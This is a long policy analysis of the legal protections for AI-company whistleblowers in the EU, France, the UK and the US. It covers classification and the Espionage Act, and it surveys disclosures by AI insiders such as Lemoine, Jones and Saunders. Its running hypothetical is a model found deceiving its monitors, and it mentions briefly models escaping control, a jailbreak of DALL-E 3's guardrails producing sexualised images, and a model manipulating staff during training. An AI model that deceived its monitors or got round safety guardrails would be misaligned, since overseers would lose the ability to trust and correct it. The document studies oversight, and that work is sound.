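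Directives bind governments, so employees normally can't use one to sue a private employer and have to rely on the national law that implements it. Koivula and Koch wrote, before August 2026, that member states hadn't yet added the AI Act to those laws, and that a 2024 Commission report had found faults in several states' versions. A lawyer could argue that Article 87 fills the gap because it is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, but an employee may not want to be the first to test this argument. If her country's law is out of date, she could also argue, as AIWI does, that the AI Act is a product safety law, which would mean that national law already covers it.

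### What an alarming test result could breach

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission's notice lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks providers must address.

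Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), and protect their models from theft. A test result showing that a model deceives its monitors breaches none of these duties, because the Act requires providers to look for such behaviour. A breach would come from the company's response, such as releasing the model without dealing with the risk, leaving the result out of its documentation or cancelling the follow-up tests. The insider would need evidence of that response as well as the test result, and the people who run tests don't always see how managers decide on a release.

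The rule on serious incidents would seldom cover a frightening test, because the Act defines a serious incident as an event that leads to actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property.

The law is less clear when a company uses a dangerous model internally and doesn't release it. The AI Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the Directive protects reports of risks that arise only from internal use.

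An insider could argue that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as its use, and that under the Act's recitals, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The company could reply that it has no obligations until it places the model on the market. I find the insider's argument stronger when the company already sells a closely related model in Europe or plans to release the new one soon, because she can then report a breach that is very likely to occur. It is weakest for a model the company keeps for its own research. That is unfortunate, since a company's most capable model may spend months in internal use before release.

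### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. The European Commission invites reports from people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who they are.

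According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), adds that three dedicated staff receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. AIWI welcomed the tool but had advised the office on it. It also acknowledged that outsiders can't verify these protections in practice.

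The tool accepts reports that the Directive does not protect. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", even if they break no rule. An insider could use the tool to report a dangerous model that breaks no rule and have no protection under the Directive if her employer found out. She could reduce this risk by explaining in the report why she suspects a breach, since she needs only reasonable grounds for that suspicion.

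The AI Office can do more about a reported breach than the California Attorney General can do about a danger that breaks no law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, access a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the company to withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office also has a panel of 60 independent experts who could help it understand a technical finding.

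It is unclear whether the office will use these powers. Wilson Sonsini reports that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with the company. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. A whistleblower might wait six months and learn that the talks were continuing. She would then have to judge whether they counted as "appropriate action", because if they did, she could not rely on a missed deadline to go to the press.

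### What the code of practice asks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission and published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, signatories should promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples of such a culture include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliating against staff who give competent authorities information about systemic risks, if those staff reasonably believe it is true. Other examples are anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that people use.

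The promise not to retaliate is broader than the Directive in that it covers systemic risks whether or not anyone has broken a law, and it isn't limited to staff in Europe. But the code gives it only as one example of a good culture, and a company could point to other examples instead. A draft from March 2025 had made non-retaliation a separate commitment. An employee couldn't sue under the final version, although the AI Office could hold a signatory's conduct against it when judging whether the company complies with the Act. The code doesn't ask companies to tolerate disclosures to the press.

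### The researcher in Paris and in San Francisco

If the researcher who found that a model deceives its monitors works in her company's Paris office, her contract might still say that Californian law governs it. Under EU rules on employment contracts, she would keep the mandatory protections of the country where she works despite that clause.

She can report to her company, to a French authority or to the AI Office. The Directive protects her equally whether she reports to an EU body or a national authority, though Koivula and Koch think the national route will probably be safer. If she isn't sure which authority to choose, she can ask the Défenseur des droits, an independent French institution that advises whistleblowers and redirects their reports.

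France's main whistleblower statute, Sapin II, also protects people who report a threat to the general interest in good faith and without direct payment, even if nobody has broken a law. A model that could escape its developer's control is plausibly such a threat. If the danger were imminent or manifest, an employee in France could take the finding to a newspaper and ask a French court to protect her job. She would be taking a big risk, because her protection would depend on how the judge interpreted "imminent", but her colleagues in California don't have even that option.

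Now suppose she has the same records but works in San Francisco under a Californian contract. Her company sells its models in Europe, so the AI Act binds it, and she can use the AI Office's tool. But the Directive doesn't protect her. No article of the Directive says where a worker must be based, but Koivula and Koch read it as requiring either a job in the EU or a contract governed by EU law, and AIWI has told Californian staff the same.

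American law gives her little protection if she writes to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to the office, and the federal immunity for trade secrets doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials. To use California's general whistleblower law, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had also broken an American law, and a court would have to accept that a foreign regulator counts as a government agency. Sending the office her records without permission would be a leak, even though the office has legal power over her employer.

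Her real protection would be anonymity, which depends on how many people had access to the records. She could describe the finding and tell the office which documents to demand, without attaching them.

Companies with European offices have employees who could report an alarming finding more safely than their American colleagues. If staff in Paris or Dublin know about the finding, they become the easiest route to a regulator. A company worried about this could keep alarming results within its American teams and credibly cite security as the reason.

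### Staff in London

Many AI researchers work in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The UK left the EU before the deadline for implementing the Directive and never adopted it. British staff rely instead on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protections to the country's main employment statute.

The Act protects workers, including many contractors and agency staff, who disclose information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger doesn't have to be unlawful, and it doesn't have to threaten 50 people as it does in California. But the worker must disclose facts. Courts have held that a bare allegation isn't enough, so a vague warning would probably not qualify.

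If nobody has been hurt yet, an AI researcher's information must tend to show that someone's safety "is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna*, an appeal tribunal read "likely" in the same section to mean more probable than not. A researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster would struggle to meet that test, although she could argue that exposing people to such a risk already endangers them. She might do better to report a breach of a legal obligation, since the Act also covers obligations under foreign law. A DeepMind employee in London could rely on a suspected breach of the EU's AI Act or of SB 53.

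A worker gets protection most easily by telling her employer. She can also go to a "prescribed person", an official body that the government has listed for particular subjects, if she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true and within that body's remit. As of 2025, the list included regulators for finance, data protection, and health and safety, but no AI body, not even the AI Security Institute, the government's team for testing advanced models. The institute's staff are among the best qualified in the world to interpret a safety finding, but a worker who sent them one would have to meet stricter conditions for protection than a worker who reported a privacy breach to the data protection regulator.

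Members of Parliament are on the list, but only for matters that fall within another listed body's remit. The Health and Safety Executive covers dangers to the public from people's work, which could arguably include a dangerous AI model. An MP might therefore be a valid recipient, but establishing that would take some legal argument.

The Act can protect a leak to the press. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in the circumstances. She must usually also have first raised the problem with her employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. That last condition does not apply if the failure is "exceptionally serious", but the tribunal then pays particular attention to whom she told. A model that could kill thousands of people would surely be serious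 enough, if she could show that the danger was likely. Sending the records to an expert at a safety nonprofit would probably look more reasonable than posting them online.

A contract can't stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and compensation for unfair dismissal over one is uncapped. The burden of proof is less favourable to workers than the EU's, because a dismissed worker wins only if the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal. The Act also doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, such as one that breaks the Official Secrets Act.

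## What happens if frontier AI work is classified

Most whistleblower protections in American and European law stop working when a government classifies the finding. Disclosing classified information without authority can be a crime. For example, the California Attorney General may lawfully receive a company's trade secrets but has no general right to see classified federal information.

No public evidence shows that the US government had classified any AI developer's own safety research by December 2026. But it began testing companies' models in secret that year.

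### What is secret as of December 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells officials to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can hack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). Developers can volunteer to show the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, but the order doesn't require them to get a licence.

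Officials finished the rules for this system by their August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House still hadn't released the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies take part.

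A developer that takes part may not learn much about its own model. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the government will share results with developers only "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that developers without security clearances may never see the results, and that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The San Francisco researcher could therefore be unable to read about the most alarming test of her model. The government testers who can read about it are also restricted. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), quotes insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements that come with early access, probably to protect the companies' models.

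Two other arrangements bring companies close to government secrets. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre early access to unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX, signed deals the same month to run AI on the Pentagon's highly classified networks. More than 600 Google employees had asked their chief executive to refuse. Anthropic wasn't among the eight, but the NSA reportedly kept access to its Mythos model under a waiver (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

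The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, governs how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. It orders them to write testing methods "at appropriate classification levels" and offers to help companies vet their staff. A classified annex is due within 90 days. Nothing in the public text makes a company's own research secret.

The closest example of a secret finding from a company emerged on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. Officials said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, an American official said the discovery was separate from research that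 Anthropic had published that week and declined to name the companies. Neither story describes the discovery as classified, but companies have a good reason to keep the details quiet, since publishing them would help anyone who wanted to read other people's messages.

Outsiders don't know whether the memorandum's annex mentions companies' research, what the testing agreements require companies to keep secret, or how many AI researchers hold clearances.

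### Four ways to make research secret

American presidents set the rules for classifying most information by executive order. President Obama's 2009 order lets officials classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, or if someone produces it for the government. The results of tests that a company runs on its own model, with its own computers and money, meet none of these conditions. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security, and from classifying anything to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

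This is less clear once a company shares its results. The NSA could certainly classify its own analysis of them. It might also argue that it controls whatever the company gave it under a testing agreement, but the company would have a strong case that its original records remain unclassified.

A company that accepts a classified contract agrees to keep secret whatever the government specifies, and only staff with security clearances may do that work. The company's independent research can also become classified if it draws on classified material.

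Suppose a developer trains a special version of its model on intelligence reports, and a researcher finds that this version deceives its monitors. Her records may contain extracts from the reports, and even if they don't, they could show an enemy how a military system fails. The commercial version might have the same fault, and a test of that version using public data would normally remain unclassified. But a cautious security officer could well ask her to treat both results as secret.

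Companies sign these contracts voluntarily, but the government might be able to force them to sign. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of how the United States could run its own project to build human-level AI, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets a president make companies accept contracts that national defence requires. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that lawyers dispute whether the government could use the act to take over AI development, especially without the agreement of Congress or the courts.

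Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor not to disclose an invention, even a privately funded one, if a defence agency thinks that publishing it would harm national security. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received such an order over an encryption device he had designed. The government withdrew the order after a public outcry. About 6,000 orders are in force, mostly on inventions that the government helped to fund.

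The government can issue a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act only after a company applies for a patent, and researchers can discover that a model lies without applying for one. The act could cover a new method of attacking encryption or protecting a model, but a developer could avoid an order by keeping the method a trade secret.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons, or about producing or using the material in them, is secret from the moment it is created unless the government has declassified it, regardless of who paid for the work. In 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb worked, even though the author had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided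 whether the rule is constitutional.

This law could already cover some of a developer's privately funded safety research. If a model gave a tester a workable bomb design, the transcript could be secret even if no official had ever seen it. The law wouldn't cover a finding that a model had escaped its controls or explained how to grow a pathogen. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI research secret in the same way.

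The government can also restrict models without classifying anything. In June it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, which lasted until the end of the month. Anthropic withdrew both models from the public worldwide because it couldn't block foreign users separately. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that companies had been complying with the new review system under pressure, probably because resisting would hurt them more. A company under that pressure might keep a safety finding quiet because an official asked it to.

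### What changes for the researcher

Suppose the San Francisco researcher found the deceptive model while working on a Pentagon contract, and the government has lawfully classified her records.

If frontier AI work were classified, an insider would need a clearance to see alarming safety findings, and she would have to sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose secrets. If the government revoked her clearance, she would probably lose her job, and since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling judges have generally refused to review whether such decisions were right. Fewer colleagues would be allowed to see the findings. Many AI researchers in California are foreign citizens, who can't normally get American clearances, and outside reviewers could have the same problem. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies that signed a voluntary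 accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December to monitor model safety, but an auditor without a clearance couldn't see the findings.

Classification would make even a general warning risky. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit writing that touches on it for official review before publishing, even after they leave their jobs. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had skipped the review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained any secrets.

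An insider who leaks records of an alarming safety finding could go to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917. The act covers information "relating to the national defense", and the maximum sentence is ten years for each count. A person who lawfully holds such information commits a crime by wilfully giving it to someone who isn't entitled to receive it. If the insider describes the finding from memory, prosecutors must also show that she had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. Most courts haven't required this for documents.

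Courts have limited the Espionage Act to information that the government closely guards, so it is very unlikely to cover a developer's ordinary test results, even if they would be useful to a foreign military. If the government classified the records, their classification markings would be strong evidence against an employee who leaked them.

The Espionage Act has no defence for disclosures that benefit the public. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, stood trial in 1973. When his lawyer asked him why he had copied the documents, the judge didn't let him answer. The judge later dismissed the case over government misconduct, which included a burglary of the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

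Secrecy also makes a leaker easier to find. In May 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, printed a classified report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. The agency checked its logs and found that six people had printed the report. One of them, Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. The FBI arrested her two days before the story appeared, and a judge later sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

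Newspapers have more legal protection than their sources. The Supreme Court refused to stop the publication of the Pentagon Papers in 1971, and the government has never convicted a newspaper under the Espionage Act for printing secrets. The researcher could still find a reporter willing to publish her records, but she would risk prison as well as the job loss and lawsuit she risked before classification.

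| Whom she gives the records to | Unclassified | Classified |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Lawful | Lawful if the manager has a clearance and needs to know |
| California's Attorney General | Lawful under SB 53 if the danger is grave enough | Probably a crime |
| A federal inspector general | Lawful for many concerns | Lawful through a secure channel |
| A congressional intelligence committee | Lawful for many concerns | Lawful through a secure channel |
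| A safety nonprofit or newspaper | Her employer can fire and sue her | A crime |

### The official routes and their record

Employees of government contractors have a federal protection that most private employees lack. A law that took effect in 2013, and that Congress made permanent in 2016, covers them if they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. They can report it to a manager who handles such matters, a member of Congress, an official who oversees the contract, or an inspector general, a federal agency's internal watchdog. If they complain of retaliation and the agency doesn't help them within 210 days, they can sue their employer in federal court.

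The rule doesn't depend on classification, so it may already protect staff at developers with federal contracts, although a judge might require the danger to be connected to the contract. Its wording resembles SB 53's, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a danger may be hard to prove when experts disagree about it.

The 2013 law excludes information that contractors' staff learn while working for an intelligence agency such as the NSA. Since 2018, these workers have had a separate protection for reports to an inspector general, the agency's head or the congressional intelligence committees, but they can't sue under it. If an agency punishes them, they have to ask an inspector general, and ultimately the executive branch, for a remedy.

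A formal process also exists for taking an "urgent concern" about an intelligence activity to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The definition of "urgent concern" excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", and an official could easily argue that a dispute over whether a model is safe enough to use falls under that exclusion.

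These routes have a mixed record. In 2002 three retired NSA employees and a congressional aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that the agency was wasting money on a surveillance system. Thomas Drake, who still worked at the NSA, helped the investigators. The inspector general largely supported the complaint in a secret report. In 2007 FBI agents looking for the source of a newspaper story searched the homes of all five. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act in 2010, then dropped those charges in 2011 when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

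A 2019 complaint got much further. On 12 August an intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress. The inspector general told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and it became public on 26 September, 45 days after the officer filed it. The House impeached Trump that December, and he dismissed the inspector general the following April.

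The 2019 officer had an inspector general willing to defy his superiors, and the next officer to come forward may have less protection. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

Going directly to Congress doesn't guarantee action. Ellsberg gave much of the Pentagon Papers to Senator William Fulbright in late 1969. Fulbright asked the Pentagon to release the study but didn't publish it when the Pentagon refused. Ellsberg went to the press more than a year later.

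### Dissent channels in a government project

If the government ran its own AI project, almost every safety finding might be secret, and staff would need somewhere to take a disagreement. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel, a formal procedure for objecting to a decision without going through one's own managers. Some agencies only make sure that leaders see the objection, while others have to investigate it and try to settle it. She thinks the second approach would suit technical disputes about models.

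Hastings-Woodhouse's main example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. When an employee files an objection, a three-person panel reviews it. The members should have expertise in the subject and, ideally, come from outside the employee's chain of command. A surrogate can present the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would open a version for AI work to contractors, since contractors would do much of that work.

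Staff don't always accept the outcome. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the commission's procedure to argue that the plant should close until its owner could show that it would survive an earthquake on a newly discovered fault. Qualified reviewers rejected his argument, but he thought they had misjudged the risk. In August 2014 the Associated Press reported on his confidential objection. An AI project would probably produce many disputes of this kind.

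A panel may also be too slow if a model is misbehaving during training. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under an hour. She would also let any technical employee stop a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would have no dealings with the model, so that it couldn't manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

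A saboteur could abuse the power to order a pause. She considers a weaker version, in which staff could only request a pause, but worries that approval might take too long if a model were improving itself quickly. Her preferred version requires senior approval for any pause of more than an hour, which limits the damage a saboteur could do.

Channels like these could make a leak less necessary, but the public wouldn't learn anything from them. They also depend on staff trusting that nobody will punish them. Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels, and the federal office that handles whistleblower cases has called the legal protection for those who use them "untested". Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to protect people who use these channels explicitly. She also cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe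 less likely, so that they wouldn't have to prove a specific danger.

### Whether classification prevents leaks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants, starting on 4 October. The New York Times revealed the programme a little over four years later, on 16 December 2005, citing nearly a dozen current and former officials. By January 2007 the government had cleared more than 3,000 people for the programme, according to a leaked draft report by the agency's inspector general.

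One of the sources was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who hadn't been cleared for the programme but had worked out that something irregular was going on. He called the newspaper from a public telephone in 2004. The paper held the story for about a year, partly because the White House asked it to. The FBI searched Tamm's house, but prosecutors never charged him.

Members of Congress who knew about the programme found it hard to act. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, because the secrecy rules stopped him from sharing the matter with his own staff. He complained that he couldn't consult lawyers or technical experts, and he kept a sealed copy of the letter. A senator who learned about a dangerous AI model under similar rules might also struggle to judge it.

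The warrantless wiretapping program stayed secret for about four years, even though thousands of people eventually knew about it. Only a handful spoke, probably well under 1% of those with access, and some of them may not have had access themselves. That was still enough to expose the program, but what they revealed was easier to understand than most safety findings, since any lawyer at the Justice Department knew that wiretaps normally needed a warrant.

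The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from the American public for about three years, until the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Most of the roughly 125,000 people it employed at its peak in 1944 didn't know what they were making, and newspapers followed a voluntary censorship code. Neither condition holds at an AI company, whose engineers know what they are building and whose products millions of people use.

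Even under the Manhattan Project's secrecy, security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of staff leaking classified information. Several scientists and technicians spied for the Soviet Union, including Klaus Fuchs, who gave it details of the bomb's design. In July 1945, seventy scientists in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The petition went through official channels, but Truman didn't see it before the bombing, and the army kept it secret for more than a decade.

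Both programmes are famous because they came to light. A secret programme that never leaked and that the government never declassified wouldn't appear in any comparison, so the known cases make classified work look leakier than it is. The Manhattan Project also suggests that people who want to help a foreign government and people with moral objections respond differently to secrecy laws. Fuchs risked prison to give the Soviet Union what he knew. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project in 1944 when he learned Germany wasn't close to building a bomb, didn't publish his reasons until 1985.

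## What insiders disclosed before July 2026

Some AI company insiders spoke up between 2022 and June 2026 despite risking their jobs, equity and reputations, though none seems to have been prosecuted for it. Most described how their company behaved or said they were worried, and a few passed on evidence of what a model had done. No known leak from those years contained a test result showing that a model could cause a catastrophe.

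### Evidence of what a model did

In 2021 Google assigned Blake Lemoine, a software engineer, to test whether LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, produced hate speech. After exchanging thousands of messages with it, he decided it was sentient and told Google, which disagreed. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee, according to Washington Post passages in Slashdot's *The Google Engineer Who Thinks the Company's AI Has Come to Life*. SFist (2022) cites a New York Times report that he also gave a senator's office documents about alleged religious discrimination at Google.

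Google put engineer Blake Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June 2022. Before he lost access to his account, he told a mailing list of 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient, and nobody replied. He published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA online. Maruf reported in *Google fires engineer who contended its AI technology was sentient* that the company dismissed him for violating its employment and data security policies. Google said it had reviewed LaMDA 11 times and found his claims "wholly unfounded".

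Lemoine published the transcripts, so outsiders could check his claim. He had access to the evidence and was willing to risk his job over it, but most AI researchers who commented thought he had mistaken fluent text for a mind, so any count of leaks will include some false alarms.

In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, found a way around the guardrails on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator used in Microsoft's Copilot Designer. He did this through his own research and didn't need access to anything secret. Microsoft closed his internal report and told him to contact OpenAI, according to a note that GeekWire published. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he delete it, and he did.

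Jones then wrote to two senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general, and met Senate staff. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) told the board he had sent it more than 200 worrying images. He said the prompt "car accident" alone had produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. He also said the internal channel he had tried was an email address that forwarded messages to five people and gave no tracking number.

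*Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that the commission confirmed receiving Jones's letter but declined to comment further. Microsoft and OpenAI say they investigated immediately and found nothing wrong with their guardrails. According to AIWI's *Shane Jones*, however, people who later tried similar prompts found that they no longer worked. The product stayed on sale, and Jones still works at Microsoft.

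Anyone could type the prompts Jones used, as CNBC did, so he could prove his point without handing over confidential records. An insider worried about an unreleased model can't do this, but she may be able to tell outsiders what to test once the model is out.

The third group with evidence of a model's behaviour labelled data for xAI. In September 2025 more than thirty current and former workers told Business Insider that people had asked Grok, the company's chatbot, for sexual material involving children, and that Grok sometimes produced it. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of press stories based on unnamed insiders, adds that xAI reported no such material in 2024 to the American organisation that collects these reports. In February 2026 former staff gave The Washington Post internal documents and said that safety teams had repeatedly warned managers. French police raided xAI's offices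 within days, but the story probably didn't cause the raid, because raids take time to plan.

The best-known leak of a technology company's research on harm came from Facebook, not an AI developer. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave The Wall Street Journal, regulators and Congress thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Those findings were in plain English and concerned harm that the company's researchers thought was already happening, so they were easier to grasp than most AI safety findings.

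### Accounts of hurried tests and weak security

People who ran or watched OpenAI's tests have described the process more often than the results. In July 2024, three unnamed people told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. One of them said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

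OpenAI denied cutting corners. In the same story, carried by the Sun Journal, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, said that a week had been enough but that the timing was "squeezed". The company planned to launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests turned up anything alarming. Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the sources were complaining that the testing was poor, not that the company had hidden a result.

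OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. But in April 2025, eight people familiar with its testing told the Financial Times that evaluations of its main models had shrunk from months to days, and that the company had tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. They also cited one test result. Testers of a previous model had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month test, which suggests that a test lasting days could miss them. AIWI says that METR, the outside evaluator, corroborated the account.

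Staff have also talked to the press about resources for safety work. In May 2024, unnamed sources told Fortune that OpenAI had never given its superalignment team the share of computing power it had promised (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024).

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there, made similar complaints. He signed the open letter in June and testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, and he asked Congress for outside testing, legal protection and a clear point of contact for insiders. He cited one test result, that OpenAI's newest model could help experts plan to reproduce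 a known biological threat, but OpenAI had published it a few days earlier.

A break-in at OpenAI took much longer to reach the public. In April 2023 executives told staff at a company-wide meeting that a hacker had got into the internal messaging system and taken details about the company's technology. They also told the board, but not the public. The New York Times reported the break-in about fifteen months later, in July 2024, citing two unnamed people.

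### Concerns that started inside the company

On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said several staff researchers had written to the board to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The letter was reportedly one of the board's many grievances against Altman. Reuters couldn't review a copy, and The Verge then quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter.

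If the letter existed, it was an internal report to people who could remove the chief executive, and journalists learned of it only because others told them. Most colleagues sided with Altman, and more than 700 had threatened to quit unless he returned.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also went to the board. He says he wrote a memo arguing that the company's protection against foreign spies was "egregiously insufficient" and shared it with some colleagues and leaders. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of directors. In his account, summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, HR gave him a formal warning for doing this.

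OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, along with Pavel Izmailov, a reasoning researcher who had spent time on the safety team, alleging that both had leaked information. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it wasn't clear what information the company meant. Aschenbrenner says his alleged leak was a planning document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–28, but he says the company had already published a similar timeline.

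Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him that, without the security memo, it would have warned him instead of firing him. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns hadn't led to his dismissal. It has never published the document, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, colleagues had reason to think that even reporting to the board was dangerous. He did well afterwards, writing a widely read essay on the future of AI and, as Fortune described, turning it into the investment thesis for a hedge fund.

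When Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in 2025, he wrote to colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Other people took his message outside the company, and WIRED published it in December along with a memo from the chief strategy officer. Four unnamed people had told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms.

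### Warnings from people under their own names

Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years as a researcher. In October he told The New York Times that the company had broken copyright law by training models on other people's work. The newspaper was suing OpenAI, and the next month its lawyers named him in a court filing as someone likely to have relevant documents. He died days later. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. His concern was legal and not about dangerous models, although people often count him among AI safety whistleblowers.

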